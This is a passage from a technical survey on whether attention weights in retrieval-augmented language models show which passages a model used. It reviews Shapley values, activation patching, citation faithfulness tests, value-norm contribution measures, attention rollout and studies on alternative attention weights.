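Deletion has a more serious problem when two passages say the same thing. Suppose the retriever returns two copies of passage A. The model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 from memory alone and 0.9 with one or both copies. Deleting one copy changes nothing, so each copy has a deletion score of zero, even though together they raised the probability by 0.4. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem for training data. If two copyright owners hold nearly identical data, removing either's hardly affects the model, so a royalty based on deletion would pay neither of them.

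Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by considering every possible combination of items. If $v(S)$ is the probability of the answer when the model has only the set $S$ out of $n$ items, the Shapley value of item $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

An item's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which the items can be added one at a time. If there are two copies of the same item, whichever comes first adds 0.4 and the second adds nothing, so each copy averages 0.2 over the two possible orders. Shapley values always add up to the full effect of the items, but deletion scores may not.

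Like Shapley values, attention weights split between duplicates. In the example, the two copies get 0.40 each, whereas a single copy got 0.67. But unlike Shapley values, the weights sum to 1 whether or not the passages had any effect. If the model had already known the answer with certainty, both copies would have a Shapley value of zero but still share most of the weight.

The equal split depends on how one defines the value of a set. *MaxShapley* (2025) breaks an answer into key points and values a set of sources by the best support any one of them gives each point. If one source's support for a point scores 1.0 and another's scores 0.8, the stronger source gets 0.6 of the credit and the weaker one 0.4. A language model rates the support, so the method divides credit for supporting the answer without measuring how much each source influenced it.

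Calculating Shapley values exactly takes many model runs, since $n$ items form $2^n$ combinations. Ten passages require 1,024 runs. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, estimated the values for ten passages from only 100 runs. They compared the estimates with the retriever's ranking for two retrievers and three language models. Depending on the combination of retriever and language model, the retriever's top passage was outside the three most influential for 16 to 77.5 per cent of questions. In many of these combinations, the ranking was a poor guide to what influenced the answer.

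Real documents often state the same fact in more than one place. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. In their main test sample, 19.5 per cent of questions depended on a fact that the document also stated outside the place marked as its source. For example, one question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The answer, 92 per cent, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

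Yuan and colleagues then covered the marked source of such facts with a grey box, or with a marker for a text-only model, and asked the questions again. Four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, kept 76 to 94 per cent of their correct answers, but only 20 to 53 per cent when the researchers covered every copy. Depending on the model, 41 to 56 per cent of correct answers were lost only when every copy was covered. Masking a single place would not have revealed that these answers depended on the document. Covering random lines of the same area changed only 3.7 to 10.1 per cent of answers, so damage to the page does not account for the result. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 correct answers per model.

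They also tried ContextCite, which estimates the effect of each block of text from many random deletions. A marked source with copies elsewhere scored about a third as high as a source without copies, while all the copies together scored about as high as a single source without copies. Jacovi and Goldberg note that any display of importance by colour or number assumes that the parts of an input contribute independently. This is false for duplicates, because the effect of one copy depends on whether the others are present.

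When two places state the same fact, none of these methods can identify which copy the model read. Yuan and colleagues point out that covering one, the other or both leaves that question open.

### Swapping internal states

Deletion tests a model without examining its internal states. Activation patching changes those states directly, by taking an internal state from one run and inserting it into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for the technique, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

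*PatchLens* (2026) explains this with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads a model to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" to "Rome". Researchers run both prompts and save the internal states from the first. They then run the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the model's vector at one layer and position with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that vector was sufficient to carry the difference between the two prompts. If nothing changes, the model held the information somewhere else. Researchers repeat this for many layers and positions to trace where the information travels.

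With retrieved items, the two runs can differ in a single passage. The patch then shows which internal states carry that passage's effect, while deleting the passage shows only that it had an effect. Both inputs can be ordinary text, which weakens the objection about unusual inputs, although the patched run combines states that would not normally occur together. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of how to alter the input and score the output could change how the results are interpreted, and that some alterations seemed to push models into abnormal behaviour.

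### Citations that support an answer without explaining it

Many RAG systems add citations to their answers. Readers can easily mistake a cited passage for the source of a statement when the model already knew the answer and the passage happens to agree. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers "Paris" both with and without a passage naming Paris. Replacing the passage with one that names Rome shows whether the model follows a changed passage, but not where the original "Paris" came from. A model that switches to "Rome" may still have relied on memory when the passage agreed with it.

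Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, set three conditions for a faithful citation. The cited document must be among those retrieved, support the claim, and have had a causal effect on the claim. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model produces an answer from memory and then finds a document to cite for it, perhaps by matching words. For example, a model that knows Berlin is the capital of Germany might cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

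Researchers tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources in its answers. The model answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset, with five retrieved passages for each question. They then took a phrase the model had given a citation for, added it to the end of a different passage, and had the model answer again. When the question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. Command-R+ then cited the Nixon passage for the actor's name, along with the two passages it had cited before.

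The researchers counted only the cases in which the new answer repeated the original phrase.

| Passage that received the phrase | Cases counted | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Random passage retrieved for another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Passage the model had cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

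An altered passage might have contained enough information to justify the citation. To check this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases where the model had cited an altered passage and gave it only that passage. The model reproduced the phrase in 14 to 21 per cent of these cases, compared with 30 to 43 per cent when it was given passages it had originally cited. They concluded that most of the altered passages did not contain the claim.

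Wallat and colleagues summarise the result as up to 57 per cent of citations lacking faithfulness, which is a broader claim than the test supports. The test measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, and that rate could be higher or lower than the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The test also does not show that the answers came from memory. Command-R+ could have learned the actor's name from the genuine passages, which were still in the prompt, and then cited every passage that contained the name. Even so, a citation to the Nixon passage does not identify where the model got this fact.

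Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and found lower rates. They planted four words from the model's answer in a retrieved passage that it had not cited. On Natural Questions, the model moved its citation to that passage for 52 of 371 sentences, or 14.0 per cent. Across four datasets the rate was 10.7 per cent. In one case it cited the plot of a Batman cartoon for the fact that Heath Ledger played the Joker, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt. The gap from Command-R+ may be partly because Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to displace the original source, whereas Command-R+ could cite both.

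When the researchers planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, the model cited those passages at least once in 79 to 90 per cent of cases. When they ran the test without planting anything, it did so in every case. The raw figures can therefore be misleading, because the high rate came from selecting passages the model had already cited.

These tests compare inputs with outputs. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to find out what makes a model add a citation in the first place. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short factual questions, each with one document. In one run the document held the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". In the other it stated an unrelated fact in a similar form. Just after the answer, they compared the logit for an opening square bracket, which begins a citation, with the logit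 for a full stop. They scored each patch by how much of the difference between the two runs it restored:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

"Clean" is the bracket's lead over the full stop with the relevant document, "corrupted" is its lead with the unrelated document, and "patched" is its lead after the swap. If the clean lead is 4, the corrupted lead is −2 and the patched lead is 1, the score is 0.5, so the patch restored half of the tendency to cite.

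The strongest early signal came from a match between names. The model's first layer processed "Uganda" in the document, and later layers passed the result to "Uganda" in the question. The question's text was the same in both runs, but swapping the model's internal state at "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation. Many heads and feed-forward parts in the middle layers then added to the effect. Disrupting a single head in layer 15 removed over 60 per cent of the citing behaviour, though no single head could restore more than about 30 per cent.

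Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on whether it cited a document. We would expect that state to be central if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. They also found that multiplying the output of the components they had identified by 1.2 restored over 90 per cent of missing citations but barely changed the accuracy of the answers.

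This is good evidence that, in this model, citing depends heavily on whether the document and the question name the same thing. It is weaker evidence about what the answers depend on, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced "Kampala". The model may well have taken the word from the document and cited the document for a separate reason. They also studied only one model, mostly with a single document in the prompt. The same doubt applies when a model states directly which document mattered.

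### The argument for reading weights as use

Attention weights have an advantage over citations because they are part of the computation that produces the answer. The argument that they show what a model uses starts from this fact, but it needs five premises.

| Premise | What goes wrong if it is false | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| P1. Items affect the answer only through the weighted sum. | An item can reach the answer by a route that its weight does not measure. | Tests on stored facts and knowledge graphs |
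| P2. The items' value vectors are alike in size and effect. | An item with a large weight can add very little. | Why a large weight can carry a small contribution |
| P3. Other weights would have given another answer. | The weights did not determine the answer. | Whether different weights can give the same answer; Conflicting passages and the model's own memory |
| P4. An item gets weight for its content. | Weight can go to an item because of its position or format. | Attention over passages as a measure of relevance |
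| P5. One number per item can sum up the weights of many heads. | Different ways of combining the heads can rank the items differently. | Which attention heads show what the model used |

The conclusion is that the item with the most weight is the one the model used most. P1 means that an item affects the answer only through its contribution, $\alpha_i v_i$. Given P2, a reader can rank the contributions by weight without examining the value vectors. P3 connects the ranking to influence, since the weights did not decide the answer if they could have been quite different without changing it. P4 is needed to conclude that the model used the knowledge in the item, and P5 is needed for there to be a single ranking.

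Duplicate passages are a problem for the argument even if all five premises are true. In the example, two copies of passage A have the highest weights, but deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged. The conclusion can hold for these copies only if "used" is defined by a measure that shares credit between them, as Shapley values do.

P1 is doubtful for most current systems because of the side routes described in the previous section. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the effect takes these routes, and to test the other premises, which may be nearly true in one system and far from true in another. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation is simpler than the model it describes. They therefore consider a single counterexample uninformative, and recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks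 and kinds of input.

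## Why a large weight can carry a small contribution

Premise P2 is that the value vectors of retrieved items are similar in size and effect. If they are, the item with the most weight also adds the most to the output. Researchers have tested this premise directly, since anyone who can access a model's attention weights can usually access its value vectors too.

### From weight to contribution

A layer does not pass on a head's weighted sum as it stands. It first multiplies the sum by the head's output matrix, which turns the short vectors used inside the head (often 64 entries) into vectors of the model's full width. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, moved this multiplication inside the sum. If $W_O$ is the head's output matrix, then

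$$o = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_j v_j\Big) W_O = \sum_j \alpha_j \,(v_j W_O) = \sum_j \alpha_j f_j$$

The step is exact because multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. Item $j$ therefore contributes $\alpha_j f_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is its weight and $f_j = v_j W_O$ is its transformed value. In a layer with several heads, its contribution is the sum of these products over the heads.

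In this version of the example, the three passages about Australia's capital keep their original weights but have new values. The first entry still pushes the model towards "Canberra" and the second towards "Sydney", and the output matrix has already been applied to the values.

| Passage | Weight | Transformed value | Contribution | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Canberra) | 0.67 | (0.2, 0) | (0.13, 0) | 0.13 |
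| B (Sydney) | 0.24 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.49) | 0.49 |
| C (rainfall) | 0.09 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 |
| Sum | 1 | | (0.14, 0.50) | |

The model leans towards "Sydney", although A has almost three times the weight of B. B's value vector is ten times as long as A's, so B contributes more despite its lower weight.

The comparison has to use the values after the output matrix, because the matrix can change their relative sizes. Suppose the values in the table were the raw ones, and the output matrix multiplied the first entry by 10 and left the second unchanged. A's contribution would then be (1.33, 0), the total would be (1.42, 0.50), and the model would lean towards "Canberra".

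### Contributions that cancel

Two long contributions can also cancel. Suppose A and B both score 2, so that the weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. A's value is now (1, −1), which pushes towards "Canberra" and away from "Sydney", and B's is (−1, 1). Their contributions add up to zero, so the output of the step is just C's contribution, (0.006, 0.006). *Warranted Attention* (Yu and Ha, 2026) points out that the sum would still be zero if both opposed values were doubled. The later parts of the model receive only the sum, so the doubling would not affect them.

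Because deleting an item also raises the other weights, an item with a small contribution can still have a large influence. Deletion divides each remaining weight by $1-\alpha_j$, so the new output is $(o - \alpha_j f_j)/(1-\alpha_j)$. Subtracting the old output gives the change:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(o - f_j)$$

*DropKV* (2026) uses this formula to decide which stored keys and values a model can discard to save memory. In the table's example, deleting B moves the output from (0.14, 0.50) to (0.19, 0.01), a distance of 0.49. Deleting A moves it to (0.03, 1.49), a distance of 1.00. A adds little to the output, but deleting it has the larger effect because most of its weight then goes to B. Ranking the passages by weight would correctly put A first for the effect of deletion. The usual explanation would still be wrong, because A mattered mainly by keeping weight away from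 "Sydney" and hardly at all by supplying "Canberra".

### How much the values vary in trained models

These examples use invented numbers, so P2 could be nearly true in practice. Kobayashi and colleagues tested P2 on BERT, an early transformer that processes a whole text at once and fills in missing words. They ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through its 144 heads and measured the length, or norm, of each transformed value. Within a head, the lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average. In the head with the widest spread, the longest was 12.66 and the shortest was 0.96.

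The mismatch was worst for full stops, commas and two special tokens that BERT adds to its input, a classification token at the start and a separator token after each paragraph. These tokens carry little meaning, and they received very large weights but made small contributions. The rank correlation between weight and length, which is 1 if both give the same ordering of tokens and −1 if the orderings are opposite, was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token and −0.25 for punctuation. For all other tokens it was −0.06. Earlier researchers had suggested that a head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect, and the short values support that explanation.

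Within a typical BERT head, P2 is a fair approximation for ordinary words, with modest errors that are mostly unrelated to the weight. It is a poor approximation for separators and punctuation, and it fails systematically for common words. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed values (a rank correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank, counting from the most common word), while the weights showed almost no such pattern (0.06). So when someone adds up the weights of all the tokens in a passage, much of the total may come from commas and common words that contribute little.

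Kobayashi and colleagues also used a German-to-English translation system to test whether contributions match words to their translations better than weights do. For each English word, they took the German word with the highest weight, or with the longest contribution, and compared the pairs with human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with contributions, compared with 28.4 per cent for fast_align, a standard alignment program. Much of the improvement came from the token that marks the end of the sentence, which drew large weights but had short values. Agreement with human alignments makes the contributions more plausible, but it doesn't show whether they are faithful.

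Later work on saving memory gives evidence from newer models. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Engineers shrink this store by discarding tokens that seem unimportant, which many methods judge by attention weight. *CriticalKV* (2025) also uses the transformed values. Adding this to three existing methods cut the loss of quality by more than half on average, in tests with three language models on 29 datasets. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) compares attention weights with transformed values in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Some tokens were high on both, but the overall patterns differed considerably. The range of the transformed values also widened in deeper layers, so P2 may be least safe in the layers nearest the answer.

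A long contribution may point away from the output, as in the cancelling example, and a measure of length cannot detect this. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction to the norm-based analysis. They measure how far each contribution extends along the direction of the output:

$$c_j = \frac{o \cdot (\alpha_j f_j)}{\lVert o\rVert^2} = \alpha_j \times \frac{\lVert f_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert} \times \cos(o, f_j)$$

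The double bars stand for length, and the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The shares add up to 1, like attention weights, but an item that opposes the output gets a negative share. In the table's example, the shares of A, B and C are 0.07, 0.91 and 0.02, while their attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

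Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared their measure with raw weights and with two versions of weight times length. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families, on school mathematics problems and educational web pages. For each measure, they set the values of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. They also removed the bottom-ranked tokens, which should do little harm if the ranking is good. At every removal rate, raw attention weights did worst in both tests, adding length improved the results, and adding direction improved them further.

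The test somewhat favours measures that include values over those built from $\alpha_j$ alone, because setting a value to zero removes exactly $\alpha_j f_j$ from the step. The test also excluded attention sinks from the removals, because deleting those tokens does disproportionate damage. But the damage to the model's predictions arises after many further layers, so the definition alone doesn't explain the result.

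The projection can also give a share of zero to an item whose removal would greatly change the output. In the cancelling example, the contributions of A and B are at right angles to the small output that remains, so both get a share of zero and C gets a share of 1. Yet deleting A would move the output from (0.006, 0.006) to (−0.87, 0.89).

### Removing the value but keeping the weight

Another approach is to remove a value and measure what changes by the end of the layer. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, call this value zeroing. To find how much token $i$ takes from token $j$, they replace $j$'s value with zeros in every head and recompute the layer's output for $i$:

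$$C_{ij} = \text{distance}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\,\neg j},\ \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the usual output vector for token $i$, $\tilde{x}_i^{\,\neg j}$ is the output with $j$'s value set to zero, and the distance is one minus their cosine similarity. The keys and queries stay the same, so the other tokens' weights do not change. In the table's example, zeroing A's value turns (0.14, 0.50) into (0.01, 0.50), which removes only A's contribution, whereas deleting A would also have tripled B's weight.

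The method covers the whole layer, including the feed-forward part and the residual connection, which adds the vector a token had before the attention part to that part's output. Researchers disagree about how much the residual connection matters. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) used the lengths of contributions to calculate what share of a token's new vector came from other tokens. For BERT, the estimate was 97 per cent from the attention weights alone, but 19 per cent once they included the values, the residual connection and the normalisation that rescales the result. For RoBERTa, a similar model, the full calculation gave 16 per cent.

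Mohebbi and colleagues object that the 19 per cent figure understates the role of other tokens, because the vector carried by the residual connection already contains content from them, taken in at earlier layers. Both points can be correct, since the figure measures what one attention block adds and is only weak evidence of how much of the final vector came from other tokens.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested the measures on sentences where one word decides the answer. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", BERT must choose between "do" and "does", and only "pictures" shows which is right. BERT chose correctly 96 per cent of the time before any special training, so it must have been using such words. Raw attention weights were worse than random scores at identifying them. Weight times value length did much better, and value zeroing did best.

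They then blanked out each word in turn and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The table gives the rank correlation between that fall and each measure, for BERT before and after further training on the task.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Weight times value length | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| The same, with residual connection and normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
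| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value zeroing has the highest correlation, but 0.31 is still weak, so a reader who ranked the words by this score would often get the order of their influence wrong. Including more of the layer did not always help, since the third measure did worse than the second. Mohebbi and colleagues studied only BERT and two related models, none of which generates text from a prompt as current RAG systems do.

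### When a token no longer stands for its text

Each of these measures describes one layer. The scores in the last table therefore required combining the layers, which is a likely source of error.

In the upper layers, a token's vector may hold information from other passages, so a head that attends to "Sydney" in passage B may be collecting information from passage A. Correcting for the length of the value vector would not reveal this, because the length does not show where the information came from.

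Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace weights back to the original text, which they called attention rollout. It averages the heads in each layer $\ell$ to get one table of weights, $A_\ell$, with a row for each token that attends and a column for each token attended to. It then assumes that half of a token's new vector comes from attention and half from the residual connection, and multiplies the tables for all $L$ layers:

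$$\tilde{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_\ell + I) \qquad\quad R = \tilde{A}_L\,\tilde{A}_{L-1}\cdots\tilde{A}_1$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for each token keeping its own content. Multiplying the matrices multiplies the weights along each route from an input token to a final one, then adds up the results for all the routes between them.

In the earlier example of an indirect route, "capital" gave 0.50 of its attention to passage A, and the answer token later gave 0.80 to "capital" and 0.05 to A. If we treat A as one token and assume that each token gives the rest of its attention to itself, then after halving, the answer token has 0.40 on "capital" and 0.025 on A, while "capital" has 0.25 on A. The rollout weight on A is 0.025 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.125, four fifths of which comes through "capital".

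Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, and blanked out words to measure their influence. Raw weights in the last layer had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with influence, compared with 0.71 for rollout. The gain is large, but the model was small and the task narrow. On a larger model that classifies film reviews, they measured influence with gradients instead, which show how sensitive the output is to each input. There the correlation was 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

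Rollout corrects for mixing but not for the values. It uses only the weights, so A would get the same score in the table at the start of this section whether its value was (0.2, 0) or (20, 0). Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward parts and assumes an even split between attention and the residual connection. That split gives attention more than twice the share that Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT in 2021.

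Errors build up over many layers, and multiplying the tables tends to make their rows alike. Mathematicians measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, $\kappa$, which is 0 if all tokens spread their attention identically and 1 if some two tokens attend to entirely different places. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, studies a limit on the coefficient of a rollout:

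$$\kappa(R) \le \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1+\kappa(A_\ell)}{2}$$

If every layer of a 32-layer model had a coefficient of 0.8, the limit would be $0.9^{32}$, or about 0.03. Rollout would then give nearly the same sources for every token in the text. The model's actual vectors could still differ, because the calculation leaves out the output matrices, feed-forward parts and normalisation, as Rola notes.

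In models that generate text, the first token has no earlier ones to attend to, so any weight that reaches it in the rollout calculation stays there. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would be biased towards early tokens in such models and advised correcting for it. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows uncorrected rollouts for six models, including small versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen2. The weight was concentrated on a few unimportant tokens, and the results for different sentences were hard to tell apart. A score that hardly changes with the text is of little use for a prompt with retrieved passages.

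Researchers still use rollout, but they make narrower claims with it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) defines "influence" as what the rollout matrix encodes, and distinguishes this from how the model's internal vectors change.

### Learning how much of each contribution to pass on

If weight is a poor guide to what an item is worth, a network might do better by learning the two separately. Yu and Ha built a system that does this. It computes attention weights as usual, then multiplies each contribution by a gate $g_j$, a number between 0.05 and 1 that depends on the query and the item's key:

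$$o = \sum_j g_j\,\alpha_j v_j$$

The gated weights do not have to add up to 1, so when a gate reduces one item's weight, the other items do not gain any. In the table's example, gates of 0.9 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.5 for C would change the output from (0.14, 0.50) to (0.12, 0.10). The model would then slightly favour "Canberra", even though all three attention weights are unchanged. During training, a gate rises if a larger contribution from its item would reduce the model's error, and falls if a larger contribution would increase the error.

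Yu and Ha tested the gates on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. RoBERTa received a question with up to eight candidate sentences and had to rank the ones that support the answer above the distractors. Yu and Ha trained one version with learned gates and another with every gate fixed at 1, five times each.

| Type of sentence | Average attention, gates fixed at 1 | Average learned gate |
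|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.0129 | 0.89 |
| Hard distractor | 0.0136 | 0.51 |
| Random distractor | 0.0194 | 0.47 |

Without gates, a model that ranked the sentences well gave random distractors 50% more attention than the supporting sentences. The learned gates ranked the supporting sentences above the distractors. So the network could distinguish useful sentences from useless ones, but its attention weights did not show the distinction. The training labels helped the gates learn it by marking the supporting sentences, and the settings also list a weak additional training signal for aligning the gates.

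The effect on the ranking was tiny. Yu and Ha scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a supporting sentence always comes first and 0.5 if the highest-ranked one always comes second. The score rose from 0.9111 to 0.9141, equivalent to moving a supporting sentence from second place to first in about six questions out of a thousand. Scores varied more than this between training runs of the same system, with standard deviations of 0.0084 without learned gates and 0.0045 with them. The gated version scored higher in four of the five pairs of runs, which is too few to rule out chance.

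A companion experiment with three runs suggests why the gain was so small. With the gates fixed at 1, supporting sentences received 0.63 times as much attention as random distractors. With learned gates, the same ratio, computed on the gated weights, was 3.85. This sixfold increase raised the score only from 0.9129 to 0.9134, and a version without the added attention step scored 0.9111. Most of the ranking must have come from the rest of RoBERTa, which had already processed the question and all the sentences together. Attention weights can therefore look wrong, or gates look right, at a step that has little effect on the system's output.

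Yu and Ha also measured passages' usefulness directly in a Fusion-in-Decoder system that ranked whole passages. For each of 384 questions, they took the five passages with the most attention and tried all 32 combinations of keeping or zeroing their contributions. They then calculated each passage's Shapley value, a weighted average of its effect on the probability assigned to the correct supporting passage. The rank correlation between attention and Shapley value was −0.08. In 54 per cent of cases, the contribution from the passage with the most attention made the correct choice less likely.

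This is strong evidence that attention did not indicate usefulness in that system, but weaker evidence that it did not indicate influence. A passage that pushes the model hard towards a wrong choice has a negative value here, even though the model is using it. Testing only the top five passages may also have lowered the correlation, because they were not compared with passages that got almost no weight.

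Using the correct answers to choose the best combination of the five contributions for each question raised the ranking score by 0.0425. Learned gates raised it by 0.0009 in the main experiments with the same kind of system, and lowered it by 0.0031 with LED, another model that Yu and Ha tried on HotpotQA.

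## Whether different weights can give the same answer

Premise P3 is that different weights would have given a different answer. Researchers began testing it in 2019, mostly on small networks that classify text. They soon disagreed about the results, partly because they disagreed about what counts as an explanation.

### Searching for other weights

Jain and Wallace trained networks to classify texts, answer questions and predict whether one sentence follows from another. In each network, a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), an older type of network that processes a text word by word in both directions, turned each word into a vector. A single attention step then gave each vector a weight, and a final layer made the prediction from the weighted sum.

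They first compared the weights with deletion and the gradient, two other measures of each word's importance. The gradient is the output's sensitivity to each word, calculated here with the attention weights held fixed. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of word pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.37 means the measures put just over two thirds of the pairs in the same order.

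| Task | BiLSTM: weights and gradients | BiLSTM: weights and deletion | Averaging network: weights and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Online posts, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital records, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
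| Questions that need two facts from a story | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The ranges cover the averages for the two classes. The last column comes from a simpler network that computes each word's vector from that word alone. Its weights match the gradients much better than the BiLSTM's do, which supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the BiLSTM weakens the match by mixing information from the whole text into every word's vector. However, the simpler network was markedly worse at answering questions.

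Jain and Wallace do not assume that gradients or deletion measure a word's true importance. They also accept that a long text has many irrelevant words, whose ranking by importance is mostly noise and may lower the correlation between the weights and these measures. But the same noise should affect the comparison between gradients and deletion, and those two usually agreed with each other better than either did with the weights.

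Jain and Wallace then tested P3 directly by changing the attention weights in trained networks. In one film review, the network put most of its attention on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and the median change in the probability was 0.006.

Next they searched for the weights $\alpha'$ that differed most from the original weights $\alpha$ while the prediction $\hat{y}$ stayed nearly the same:

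$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \text{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha'), \hat{y}(\alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if no item has a nonzero weight in both. In the three-passage example, swapping the weights of A and C gives a JSD of 0.25.

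For many texts, the search found weights whose difference from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that a reader shown the second chart would attribute the prediction to "was", and that the two words cannot both be responsible. The main exception was the diabetes task. When the network predicted diabetes, it relied on a few strongly predictive words, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

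### Removing the items with the most weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. They set some of a trained network's attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their networks sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings of reviews, with five or ten classes. Some networks applied attention once, over all the words, while others combined the words into sentences and then applied attention over the sentences, of which there were usually ten or fewer.

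In the networks that attended to sentences and used recurrent encoders like the BiLSTM, removing the sentence with the most weight left the prediction unchanged for 86 to 91 per cent of documents. Removing a random sentence changed the prediction even less often. On the topic task, 8.7 per cent of predictions changed when the top sentence was removed but not when a random one was, and the reverse happened in 1.3 per cent. The weights were therefore somewhat informative, but the top sentence was rarely decisive. Serrano and Smith suggest that a document often contains several clues to its class, any one of which is enough.

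They went on to remove items one after another until the prediction changed. A good ranking should reach that point after few removals. They compared the order given by the weights with the order given by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. If $d$ is the probability of the predicted class and $o$ is the weighted sum, this gradient is

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial \alpha_i} = \frac{\partial d}{\partial o} \cdot v_i$$

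The gradient depends on the item's value, and on its weight only through $o$. It measures how strongly the value pushes towards the decision. In the previous section's example, where B had a long value and the model leaned towards "Sydney", the gradient would rank B first, although A had the larger weight.

Sixteen of the networks mixed information between words or sentences before the attention step. In ten of these, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the weight order to change the prediction for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the weight order did. This is evidence against P2 as well as P3, since the gradient did better by taking the values into account. In networks without this mixing, the weights did about as well as the gradients or better, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for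 averaging networks.

The test counts only changes in the top class. A removal that cuts the probability of that class from 0.9 to 0.5 may count as having no effect, so the test probably understates how much the weights matter.

### A reply with four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for other weights. A trained network computes its weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace overrode those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words, and the search had to preserve only one output probability, so Wiegreffe and Pinter did not find its success surprising. They wanted to see a trained network that produces such weights itself.

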